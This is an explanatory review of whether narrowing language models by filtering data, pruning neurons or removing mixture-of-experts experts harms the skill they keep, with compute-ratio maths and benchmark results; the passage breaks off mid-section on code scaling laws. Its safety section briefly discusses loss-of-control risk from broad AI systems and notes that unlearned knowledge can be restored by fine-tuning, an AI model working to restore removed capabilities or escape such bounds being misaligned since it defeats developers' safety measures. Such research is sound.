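# Does removing off-task knowledge make language models worse at the task they keep?

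## What narrowing a model means and how its cost is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. The large ones that people use for programming can also discuss Roman history, recipes and medical diagnosis, because they learned from text on all of these subjects. Narrowing means any method that leaves a model with less off-task knowledge, which is knowledge that the target task (writing Python, say) does not obviously need. Developers and safety researchers have several reasons to want narrower models, but they all need to know how much of the wanted skill is lost along with the off-task knowledge. This is hard to determine because a drop in ability that seems negligible on one measure can be large on another, and many comparisons between broad and narrow models changed two or three things at once.

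### Training, and where narrowing fits in

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Software splits a huge corpus into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning, a later stage, trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to programmers' questions.

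The usual measure of progress is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better. Validation loss is the same average on text the developers kept out of training. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.00 means the correct token typically got a probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 2.01 means about 13.4%. Differences of this size will matter below.

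A developer can narrow a model before, during or after training. Before training, the developer can filter the data, deleting or masking unwanted material so the model doesn't learn from it, or change the data mixture (the proportions of code, ordinary text, mathematics and so on), at the extreme by training on code alone. During training, the developer can leave the documents in but control which parameters learn from them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) does this by steering specialist knowledge into parts of a network that can then be switched off. After training, there are three main methods. Pruning deletes parameters. Unlearning trains the finished model further to damage what it knows about a forget domain while sparing the retain domain (everything the developer wants to keep). Distillation trains a small new model to imitate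 a larger one's outputs, and the small model comes out narrow if the developer shows it only target-task material.

Narrowing differs from ordinary specialisation. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that most models sold for a particular field are general models fine-tuned on that field. A model fine-tuned on code gets better at code and presumably keeps most of its knowledge of history and medicine, so you can't tell from the label "code model" whether anything is missing.

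How thoroughly the knowledge is removed also depends on when the developer intervenes. Fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly restore what unlearning suppressed, whereas a model that never saw the documents has much less to recover. Even for such a model, Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery if an adversary has enough data and computing power, which makes sense, since the adversary would then simply be teaching it the subject.

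### Why anyone wants a narrow model

One motive for narrowing a model is efficiency. A coding assistant contains a large amount of knowledge that it never uses for coding, and every parameter uses memory and computation each time the model runs. If a smaller network could retain the coding skill, it would need less of both.

The safety motives for narrowing a model justify removing very different amounts of knowledge. The most direct is that a narrow model may have fewer dangerous capabilities. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, states the underlying principle that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it does not have. A system can infer some missing information, but only so much. Nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. Training a model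 to refuse, or filtering its outputs, leaves the capability in place for anyone who gets around the safeguard. This argument supports only a small cut, because it gives a reason to remove parts of virology but not Roman history. Even a small cut is difficult, because some of the knowledge used to make vaccines can also be used to make weapons.

Michaud and colleagues add that the internal workings of narrow systems may be easier to understand, and that engineers may be able to verify with more confidence what such systems will and won't do. These benefits seem to depend on the narrow model also being smaller or simpler. A model of the same size trained without text about viruses is presumably about as hard to inspect as one trained with it.

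A world of narrow tools might also carry less risk of people losing control of their AI systems, because a system needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own. Michaud and colleagues describe this as the more imaginative of their reasons. Drexler argues that a harmful plan with surprising side effects takes information, modelling and planning capacity beyond what the task needs, so if the design process penalizes every off-task ability, the system will have little capacity left to form such a plan. This conclusion depends on the objective being bounded and on the design process penalizing resource use and off-task effects. Pretraining on the open web meets neither condition very well, because it rewards the model for predicting every document, so developers would have to impose the constraints deliberately. They would also have to remove a lot of abilities, since even programming involves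 reading documentation, planning a sequence of steps and running commands, which are a fair part of what an autonomous agent needs.

Drexler also makes the best-developed argument on the other side, in the same report, which is that developers can limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge. Machine translation systems only turn one string of text into another, but developers train them on open-ended text because good translation requires knowledge of human motives, cultural references, sports and technical subjects. Drexler adds that news, fiction, legal codes and moral philosophy record what people did and what others thought of it, so a system trained on them could predict human approval and disapproval. Those predictions could serve as common-sense limits on the actions of AI systems, and where a prediction was uncertain, the system could consult a person. On this view, a programming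 model trained only on code might be able to delete a database but be poor at predicting when its user would strongly object.

Drexler acknowledges that a model of approval can be applied only to consequences that someone or something has foreseen, and that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks if it served unconstrained profit-seeking. The two halves of the report don't really contradict each other, because Drexler treats limited information and task-focused training as alternative ways of bounding a system and accepts that some tasks need broad, integrated knowledge of the human world. Whether programming is one of those tasks depends on how much of the job is working out what somebody meant. The objection has real force against a model trained only on code, but almost none against a model that lacks only a small part of virology.

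### What breadth could do for the target task, or to it

Safety aside, there are two opposite predictions about what off-task knowledge does to the wanted skill. A standard formula for how loss depends on scale, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use, is a convenient way to state them:

$$L(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ the number of training tokens, and $\epsilon$ the loss that remains however large $p$ and $d$ become; researchers fit the other constants to experiments. Training compute, the total amount of arithmetic, is proportional to $p$ times $d$. The formula shows where the two sides disagree, but it cannot settle the dispute because it treats all tokens alike. If ordinary text counts towards $d$ for learning Python, even if each token counts for much less than a token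 of Python, then removing it raises the loss on Python. If knowledge of recipes occupies parameters that Python could have used, then removing it is like enlarging $p$, and the loss falls. When training compute is fixed, each token of recipes also takes the place of a token of Python.

People who expect breadth to help are thinking of skills that serve many subjects, as well as the amount of data. Improvement on one kind of data from training on another is called transfer. Drexler, for example, expected a system that translates chemistry textbooks to gain from mathematics texts. For programming, the most obvious shared skill is reading. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that a model trained on almost no ordinary language will struggle to understand the request. Breadth may also help by teaching the simpler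 skills that a harder one depends on. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial puzzle, where small networks learned a compound skill only when the training data also included its simpler parts. They call the puzzle fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars work without first being trained on a library of text.

The opposite prediction is that off-task knowledge crowds out the target task. This effect should be clearest in small networks, where the parameter term in the formula is large and there is little spare capacity. Both effects can occur in the same model. When Petty and colleagues raised the share of code in pretraining, performance improved on mathematics but fell on some tasks about real-world knowledge.

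This rests on a disagreement about what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues argue that if a model is a large collection of separate task-specific circuits, it should be possible in principle to extract only the ones for programming. If its competence comes from a single unified algorithm, a narrow model as strong as a general one could be hard to make. Careful narrowing should therefore barely reduce performance on the kept task if the first view is right, but should always reduce it somewhat if the second is, however good the method gets.

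### The compute ratio

To say that narrowing "costs little" one needs a unit. Loss is a poor one, because it falls so slowly as compute grows. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into training compute. They train a baseline model on everything and, about a hundred times along the way, measure its validation loss on each subject of interest. Through those points they fit a curve that gives loss as a function of the training step $s$:

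$$L(s) = A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Inverting the curve gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss $\ell$, which is $(A/\ell)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$. The compute ratio is this step for the narrowed model's final loss, divided by the step for the baseline's final loss. At a fixed model size, steps are proportional to compute, so a ratio of 0.9 means that the baseline had reached the narrowed model's final loss after 90% of its training. A ratio of 1 means that narrowing did no harm. Ratios above 1 are possible, and would mean that narrowing helped. On a forget domain, the ideal ratio is 0.

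Suppose that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, and that a narrowed model finishes with a loss 0.5% higher than the baseline's: 2.01, say, where the baseline has 2.00. The compute ratio $r$ is the fraction of the baseline's compute that would have produced the higher loss, so

$$r^{-0.05} = 1.005, \qquad r = 1.005^{-20} \approx 0.905$$

Narrowing has raised the loss by as much as removing about 10% of the training compute would. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute because loss scales with compute to the power of −0.05, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%. Converting a ratio of losses into a ratio of compute means raising it to the twentieth power. A 1% higher loss is therefore equivalent to losing 18% of the compute, and a 5% higher loss, which still looks modest on a graph, is equivalent to losing 62%.

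The exchange rate is not constant, which is the main reason for doing the conversion separately for each subject and model size. With an exponent of −0.1, the same 0.5% gap costs just under 5%. A loss floor complicates things further. Say that 1.5 of the baseline's loss of 2.00 is irreducible and that the remaining 0.5 falls as compute to the power −0.2. A gap of 0.01 then costs about 9% of compute. Train until the loss is 1.75, and the very same gap of 0.01 costs about 18%, because the improvable part has halved. (Roland and colleagues leave the floor out of their fit, so that they can also convert the loss of a model that beats the baseline.)

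These percentages matter more to developers than to users. According to Bengio and colleagues, a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a developer at that scale will care about a tenth of the training compute. A user probably won't notice that a model has a loss of 2.01 instead of 2.00.

### When loss and benchmark scores disagree

Low loss is useful only insofar as it leads to working programs, which researchers test for with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with a score. Lourie and colleagues rely on the regularity that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Narrowing a model by choice of corpus breaks that condition. This matters because pretraining data has a larger effect than any other factor on how validation loss translates into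 loss on downstream tests, according to *LLMs on the Line* (2025).

The choice of validation text can reverse which pretraining corpus looks better. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models pretrained on two corpora, C4 (cleaned web text) and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama looked better when they matched the models by validation loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they matched them by loss on a collection of programming languages. A plausible explanation is that the makers of C4 tried to remove code from it. A model trained on C4 would then be weak at code relative to its general ability, so it would be better at other things than a RedPajama model with the same loss on code. This is a reason for studies of narrowing to measure loss on target-task text and to distrust a single loss averaged over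 everything.

Lower loss does not always go with better task performance, even when the training data is the same. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that, of two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, the one with clearly lower training loss did slightly worse on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found pairs of models, differing in one training setting, where the one with the lower validation loss did worse after fine-tuning. By contrast, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that runs from every training strategy and model size fell on a single curve relating validation loss to task performance.

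Part of the conflict comes from the scoring. For tasks where small models guess almost at random, including coding, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Accuracy counts only hits and misses, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy on individual tasks varies a lot from one saved copy of a model to the next, especially in small models. So a small experiment in which benchmark scores "did not change" is weak evidence that narrowing did no harm, because this noise could easily hide the effect of losing 10% of the compute. Loss on Python files would show that effect, but it would not show whether the model still understands a request in English, which requires a benchmark.

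### Comparisons that mislead

The most common flaw in these comparisons is that the broad model is trained on more data. Petty and colleagues give the example of earlier research that compared CodePanGu, trained on about 42 billion tokens of text and code, with a text-only PanGu model trained on about 26.5 billion tokens. Any advantage might come from the code or from the extra training data. Pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama have the same flaw, because Code Llama is Llama 2 with further training.

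Petty and colleagues used two cleaner designs. In the competitive design, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from none to 90%, so each token of code replaced a token of language. In the additive design, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens of language plus up to 132 billion tokens of code, so code made up at most half the corpus.

When the two designs are applied to narrowing, with code as the target task, they answer different questions. If both models train on the same total number of tokens, the narrow model sees more code in place of ordinary text, and the experiment tests whether that text helps programming more than the extra code does. If the narrow model wins, ordinary text may still help with programming, but less per token than code. If both models train on the same number of code tokens, the narrow model skips the ordinary text,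 and the experiment tests whether that text helps at all. The broad model trains for longer in this design, so the result needs a control trained on the same number of extra tokens of something else. Petty and colleagues trained language-only models of matching length for this purpose. When a developer filters out 1% of a corpus, the two designs are nearly the same, which makes the effect of light safety filtering much easier to measure than the effect of training only on code.

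Unequal model size also makes results hard to interpret. If someone prunes half of a network and it gets worse at Python, the cause may be the missing knowledge or the missing capacity. Comparing the pruned model with a general model of the same reduced size shows which is better for a user who can only run a small model. To isolate the effect of removing knowledge, the narrowed model and the original have to be the same size.

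Tuning is easier to overlook. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, and small models are sensitive to them. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings and found that only 7.9% came close to the best achievable loss in a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% in one with 134 million. They needed 256 configurations at each size to estimate a scaling law accurately, and could not reliably estimate one with 16. An experimenter who finds good settings for the broad corpus and reuses them on the narrow one may therefore mistake the effect of bad tuning for the effect of lost knowledge, particularly in the small models that most people can afford to train.

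## Learning one skill alone, and cutting one out of a general model

A developer who wants a model that programs and does little else can train it on programming alone from the start, or take a general model and remove the rest. Success with the second method doesn't show that the first would work. If half of a general model can be removed without harming its Python, then a finished programming skill fits in half the network, but the network may have needed training on subjects like history and medicine to acquire that skill. Michaud and colleagues studied both methods, first on an artificial puzzle and then on a small language model.

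### A puzzle that networks learn in stages

Each puzzle is a string of 0s and 1s, with a few control bits at the front followed by many random task bits. Each control bit has its own set of task bits, and the sets don't overlap. The right answer is the parity of all the task bits in the sets whose control bits are on, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn from examples which task bits belong to each control bit.

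Take three control bits and the nine task bits 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1:

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Their values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1st, 4th, 8th | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 2nd, 5th, 9th | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 3rd, 6th, 7th | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | all nine | five 1s | 1 |

The bottom row shows a composite task, and the other rows show simple ones. The composite answer is also the parity of the three simple answers (0, 1 and 0), so a network that can already do the simple tasks has a shortcut to the composite answer.

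The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four task bits in each set, so the composite task depended on 16 of the 64 task bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion samples, typically within 200 million. The researchers also trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion samples. Only a fifth of the mixed samples were composite, so a typical successful network saw at most about 40 million composite samples, compared with 2 billion for each network trained on the composite task alone.

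Parity is hard to learn because partial solutions don't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than chance, since the remaining bit flips the answer half the time. Training proceeds by small improvements, and almost none are available until the network has found nearly all the bits. The difficulty grows exponentially with the number of bits. As a rough indication, there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network that also trains on the simple tasks can learn four small parities first. Once its first hidden layer computes those, the composite task is the parity of four values, which the next layer can learn about as easily as a simple task.

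Michaud and colleagues propose this explanation, and their other runs fit most of it. Networks with a single hidden layer, which have no later layer to combine the skills, learned much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to match the deeper networks' parameter count didn't help (16 of 40 succeeded). But even the single-layer networks did better on the mixture than the deeper networks did on the composite task alone, so stacking one skill on another can't explain all of the mixture's benefit, and the experiment doesn't identify what else contributes.

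Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that nobody knows how strong such effects are in real data. The puzzle's simple tasks are components of the composite task, so their equivalents in programming seem closer to short loops and one-line functions than to Roman history, and a corpus of nothing but code is full of short loops. If so, the experiment is a reason to keep the easy examples of the target task. It supports training on broader data only where the easy version of a skill occurs mainly outside code. Working out what a request in English means is plausibly such a skill, and following a long argument may be another. Even then, a developer who knew which simpler skills mattered could keep the data for those and drop everything else.

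### Cutting a skill out after training

Narrowing a trained network to one skill would be easy if it kept each skill in its own neurons. To test whether networks do this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks until they could do both. They then tried to keep the composite task of one family and remove that of the other. They measured how much deleting each neuron changed the loss on the wanted task, and removed neurons in order, starting with those that mattered least.

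Pruning usually made accuracy on the wanted task fall quickly, but another 1,000 steps of training on that task restored it, even in more heavily pruned networks. That is too little training to learn the task from scratch, so some of the mechanism for it must have survived. The mechanism for the unwanted task often survived too, and a little training could restore that ability. How entangled the two tasks were depended heavily on the random starting point. In some networks, the most aggressive pruning permanently removed the ability to do the unwanted task.

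They got a cleaner separation by training the network further before pruning it, on the wanted task only, with a penalty called the group lasso added to the loss:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ holds all the weights going into and out of one neuron. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero, whereas an ordinary penalty on weights would shrink everything a little. Afterwards, the network could be pruned more heavily, and its ability at the unwanted task no longer came back at any level of pruning. So the entanglement seems to come from ordinary training, which does nothing to keep a network's skills apart.

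### Llama on Python

The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B, Meta's general model with about a billion parameters. The target task was predicting the next token of Python files from GitHub. Deleting every neuron in turn and measuring the damage would take too long in a model of this size, so Michaud and colleagues estimated the damage with an attribution score:

$$a_n = \Bigl|\, \sum_{w \in n} w \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \,\Bigr|$$

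The sum runs over the weights $w$ of neuron $n$. Deleting the neuron sets these weights to zero, so each one changes by its full value. The derivative $\partial L/\partial w$ is the rate at which the loss on Python changes with that weight. Multiplying each weight by its derivative and adding up the results predicts how much the loss will change. The derivatives only need to be computed once to make this prediction for every neuron. The prediction assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as the weights go to zero, which is only roughly true.

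They deleted between 50% and 95% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks, and between 50% and 90% of the dimensions of its residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Then they trained what was left on Python. For comparison, they trained networks of nine sizes on Python from scratch, and more networks by distillation, with the larger Llama-3.1-8B as the teacher. To reach a given loss at a given size, the pruned models needed far less Python data than either the distilled models or those trained from scratch. Pruning also did best in a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, where the target task was even digits.

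Michaud and colleagues call the language-model result tentative because they didn't adjust the training settings to each model's size, and probably none of the models was at its best. The comparison also counts only the Python used in the last stage, although the pruned models had already benefited from Meta's entire pretraining run.

Most surprisingly, Michaud and colleagues found that the choice of what to delete hardly mattered. Deleting components at random did more damage at first, but recovery training closed the gap. In one pair of runs, they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions. The model pruned by attribution score returned to the original loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps, and by then the randomly pruned model was at 1.301. They take this as a sign that Python skill is not confined to a set of "Python neurons", or at least not to one that attribution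 scores can identify.

On a logarithmic scale, the scores correlated with the true effect of deletion at 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions, so choosing residual dimensions by score was close to choosing them at random. The result is therefore better evidence about neurons, although it shows only that a network can relearn Python as fast after random deletions as after deletions chosen by score.

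Michaud and colleagues measured the pruned models only on Python, so how narrow those models were is unknown. A model that has lost most of its neurons and then trained only on code has probably forgotten a lot about unrelated subjects such as history, but the parity networks show that a skill can survive pruning in a form that a little training revives. The experiment does show that a general model can be turned into small Python models with little compute.

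### How much of the advantage is a head start

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared pruning with training from scratch much more fairly, though for general ability instead of a single skill. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 200 billion tokens of web text, removed half of the model by each of several methods, and retrained what remained on 50 billion more tokens. They then trained the same reduced architecture from random weights, once on 50 billion tokens to match the retraining and once on all 250 billion to match the whole process.

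Every pruning method beat the short run from scratch, but only some beat the long run. When Xu and colleagues removed entire layers, the pruned model averaged 64.4% on eight benchmarks of common sense and school science, compared with 60.7% for the short run and 66.2% for the long one. When they zeroed individual weights with a method called Wanda, the pruned model averaged 68.1%, compared with 61.6% for the short run and 67.2% for the long one. They conclude that a long run can catch up with coarse pruning but not with the finest kind. But two methods that remove larger pieces than Wanda does, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, also finished about a point ahead of the long run. Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single ordering of the data, so a difference of one point is hard to interpret.

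The advantage over the short run also depended on how much they cut. When they removed layers, it fell from 3.7 points at a 50% cut to zero at 81%. The pruned model was still 5.1 points ahead at 81% when they made every layer narrower instead.

Michaud and colleagues' networks trained from scratch on Python correspond to the short run here. Their result is useful to someone who already has a general model and limited training data. It is much weaker evidence of what a narrow model could achieve with the budget that Meta spent on the general one. Xu and colleagues didn't include distillation in their comparison, so only the small experiments support Michaud and colleagues' ranking of pruning above distillation.

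### Removing experts

Jha (2026) points out in *Half the Experts, All the Code* that the strongest open-weight coding models are mixtures of experts. This design offers more natural places to cut. Each layer contains a pool of small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them (eight out of 256, for instance) and adds up their outputs, weighted by gate values. Every expert takes up memory, even though most are idle at any moment. Despite the name, nobody assigns experts a subject, and researchers disagree about whether they develop one.

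To cut out a specialist, researchers run a small set of target-task examples, called the calibration set, through the model. They score every expert and delete those with the lowest scores. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, needed only 25 examples for each domain. Their score for an expert is a sum over the tokens $t$ that the router sent to it:

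$$I = \sum_t g_t \,\lVert e_t \rVert \,\bigl(1 - \cos(h_t, \tilde{h}_t)\bigr)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gate value and $\lVert e_t \rVert$ is the size of the expert's output, so their product measures how much the expert contributed. The last factor compares the token's representation before and after the experts acted on it ($h_t$ and $\tilde{h}_t$) and gives more weight to tokens that the layer changed a lot. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) averages $g_t \lVert e_t \rVert$ over only the tokens an expert handled, so that an important expert doesn't score low just because it is rarely used. A simpler score, routing mass, adds up the gate values. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) uses it to extract translation models from general ones, and Jha reports that half the experts could be removed with negligible loss.

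The table gives results for models that kept half their experts and were not retrained. The calibration sets were wholly or mainly coding examples, except in *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026), which used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores are percentages. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Source | Model | Target task, full → pruned | Off-task measure, full → pruned |
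|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | LiveCodeBench 63.3 → 61.1 | medical exam 92.7 → 41.8 |
| Lasby and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B | coding average 63.6 → 61.9 | multiple choice 75.0 → 69.2 |
| Lasby and colleagues | Kimi-K2 | coding average 63.1 → 62.4 | multiple choice 78.0 → 64.3 |
| Jha | Qwen3.6-35B | HumanEval+ 89.0 → 89.6; MBPP+ 77.2 → 72.8 | perplexity on general chat 5.2 → 12.0 |
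| Jha | Gemma-4-26B | HumanEval+ 92.7 → 89.0; MBPP+ 74.9 → 74.1 | perplexity on general chat 26.3 → 91.9 |
| *What We Keep of What We Forget* | OLMoE | GSM8K 45.5 → 44.3 | multiple choice 66.8 → 54.0 |

Scores on the target task fell by between zero and about four points, and most of the damage was to other tasks. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With half its experts, chosen separately for each task, the model scored 89.8% on GSM8K, compared with 89.1% for the full model, and 89.6% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, compared with 93.3%.

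Removing up to half of a general model's experts can produce a narrow model that loses little performance on the task it keeps. Removing more causes a steep drop. With a quarter of its experts left, Jha's Qwen model shrank from 36 billion parameters to 10.9 billion, and its HumanEval+ score fell to 78.7%. DeepSeek-R1, also with a quarter of its experts left, fell to 42.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

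These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the benchmarks resemble the calibration examples. Dong and colleagues also tested the DeepSeek-R1 they had pruned for coding on other kinds of work. Its score fell from 40.5% to 16.0% on tasks that involve operating a computer through its command line, which is part of a programmer's job, and from 77.1% to 38.0% on competition mathematics. Kimi-K2 shows the same weakness. The pruned model did slightly better than the original at fixing real bugs in software projects (57.6% against 55.4%), but its score on conversations that call for several rounds of tool use fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, even though its calibration data included examples of tool use. Jha explains the drop on MBPP+ in a similar way: its problems are more varied than those in HumanEval+ and seem to draw on more of the experts.

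Dong and colleagues also chose one set of experts, half of the total, to serve all of their domains at once. That model averaged 61.5% across the eight benchmarks, compared with 67.2% for the full model, and scored 57.6% on LiveCodeBench. Much of what they removed must therefore have been duplication or spare capacity that no subject needed very badly, rather than off-task knowledge. Choosing the experts specifically for coding added 3.5 points on LiveCodeBench but caused the large losses everywhere else.

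### Shared machinery

Random deletion was nearly harmless in Michaud and colleagues' experiment, but it does severe damage here. When Jha removed a random half of the experts, HumanEval+ scores averaged about 27% on Qwen and 14% on Gemma over three attempts. A badly chosen calibration set can do as much damage. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on both competition mathematics and LiveCodeBench after Dong and colleagues used ordinary web text to choose which experts to keep, and Lasby and colleagues saw coding performance collapse in the same way.

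This damage may not show up in the loss at all. The randomly pruned Qwen model had a lower perplexity on code than the intact model, 4.82 against 5.38, but the share of problems it solved was 58 percentage points lower. In a perplexity test the model always sees the correct preceding text, so its mistakes don't accumulate. When the randomly pruned model has to write a program by itself, it falls into repetition. Jha's well-chosen half of Qwen had a perplexity of 5.49, a rise in loss of about 1.2% over the intact model. With the illustrative exponent of −0.05 from the discussion of compute ratios, that would be like losing a fifth of the training compute, yet the model's HumanEval+ score didn't fall. Compute ratios make sense for comparing models from similar training runs, but not for comparing an intact model with a pruned one.

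Jha also tried keeping only the experts most specialized for coding, ranking each by its importance on coding divided by its importance on general text. The resulting model solved only 20% of HumanEval+. This ratio discards experts that are equally important for every subject, including ones that handle things code also needs, such as syntax and formatting. Adding a little of the ratio to a better ranking score also hurt. With a quarter of the experts kept, the model scored 47.0% using the mixture and 78.7% using the better score alone.

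A few experts matter a great deal whatever the subject. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing three particular experts out of roughly 6,000 in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.7 to 59.9, while removing three others left it at 8.7.

At the level of single neurons there is some specialisation by subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, picked out the most active 6.25% of neurons in each layer for several kinds of text, including code, mathematics and medicine. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random choice would give about 6%. Yet only 28–40% of a domain's top neurons were exclusive to it. (That somewhat understates the specialisation, because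 some of the nine groups were the same subject in a different format.)

This probably doesn't contradict by much the finding of Michaud and colleagues that there was no separate set of Python neurons. They studied an ordinary network without experts, and they compared the models after retraining, which can repair a lot of damage. One of Xu and colleagues' pruned models had a perplexity above 36,000 on Wikipedia text straight after the cut and about 9 after 50 billion tokens of retraining. Jha didn't retrain the randomly pruned models, so these experiments don't show whether they would have caught up as well. The choice of what to cut clearly matters for a model that is used immediately, but it may matter much less for one that is retrained for a long time.

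General ability seems to fall between the two views described earlier, a collection of separate circuits and a single unified algorithm. Some parts of the model mostly serve code and others mostly serve medicine, but they all depend on parts that every subject uses. Pruning works as long as it leaves those shared parts intact.

### What remains of the rest

For safety, it matters whether the off-task knowledge is gone. After DeepSeek-R1 lost half its experts, its medical exam score fell sharply to 41.8%, still well above guessing. Dong and colleagues also tried a much smaller cut, removing only the experts that ranked highly for one domain and not for the others. Removing the science experts lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 70.9% to 59.1%. Coding lost about two points and mathematics gained about two, which is less than one question on a 30-question mathematics contest.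 The small cut barely affected coding and mathematics, but it lowered the science score by only a sixth, and a developer worried about dangerous biology would want a far larger effect.

The losses may also be reversible. Jha retrained the quarter-sized Qwen model on 1,863 of the original model's answers, mostly about code, while keeping the surviving experts frozen. Training took less than three hours on one desktop machine. HumanEval+ rose from 78.7% to 84.1%. Perplexity on general chat, which pruning had raised from 5.2 to 30.9, fell to 9.4. About 30% of the calibration prompts were general, so the training included some chat. But so few examples can't have retaught the model much of what it used to know, so a good part of the damage must have come from disrupting knowledge it still had. Perplexity is too crude a measure to show how much.

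### Whether the general model was necessary

All of these specialists began as general models, and the experts that were kept had trained alongside the ones that were removed. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model could have learned to program as well without the other text. The parity networks show that a network can keep a skill with training that couldn't have taught it the skill from scratch. A short burst of training on a composite task helped a pruned network keep that task, but would never have taught it to a new network.

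Xu and colleagues' long training runs come closer to a test. Models that were small from the start sometimes matched or beat models pruned from a larger one, which suggests that a small model doesn't need to come from a larger one if it gets enough training. But both kinds were trained on the same 250 billion tokens of general web text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small model could do as well without such broad training data.

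The parity puzzle provides the only direct evidence here that breadth is necessary, and the material missing there was a set of components of the target task. The Python models that Michaud and colleagues trained from scratch did worse than the pruned ones, but they had also received far less training. To separate the effect of breadth from that of a head start, researchers would have to train models from scratch, with and without ordinary text, and give both the same amount of training.

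## Training code models with and without ordinary text

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary text helps a model learn to program by training models of many sizes from scratch. They did 351 training runs: 117 on code alone, 117 on a mixture of 70% code and 30% text, and 117 on a mixture of 30% code and 70% text. They conclude that text helps small models that have little code to learn from but harms a model with 0.94 billion parameters. Their runs support the conclusion about the larger model well, but the conclusion about small models depends on curves that extend beyond the range of the experiments.

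### The runs and the fitted law

The 117 configurations combine nine model sizes, from 201 million to 3.18 billion parameters, with 13 amounts of training data, from 2 to 128 billion tokens. (The paper gives the largest size as 3.8 billion, but its list of configurations stops at 3.18 billion.) The code came mostly from public GitHub repositories. Luo and colleagues cut back the largest and most repetitive languages, which left about 896 billion tokens, so even 128 billion tokens of code was only a seventh of that. They measured validation loss on 6.3 million tokens of production code from a private codebase, which is unlikely to have leaked into public training data.

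They then fitted two formulas to the losses. One is the standard formula for how loss depends on the number of parameters $p$ and training tokens $d$. For pure code, with most of the constants rounded, it came out as

$$L(p,d) \approx 0.219 + \frac{534}{p^{0.4853}} + \frac{76.1}{d^{0.2983}}$$

This formula assumes that extra data helps models of every size at the same rate. The other formula, Farseer, does not make this assumption. It has two terms. The first depends only on the model's size and gives the loss the model would reach with unlimited data. The second shrinks as the data grows, and the model's size determines both how large it is at the start and how fast it shrinks.

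Farseer fitted the runs slightly better than the standard formula, with an average error of 0.82% compared with 1.03%. It was also more accurate at predicting three runs that used much more compute, with errors between 0.1% and 1%, compared with 1.7% to 3.5% for the standard formula. Luo and colleagues therefore used Farseer to compare the mixtures.

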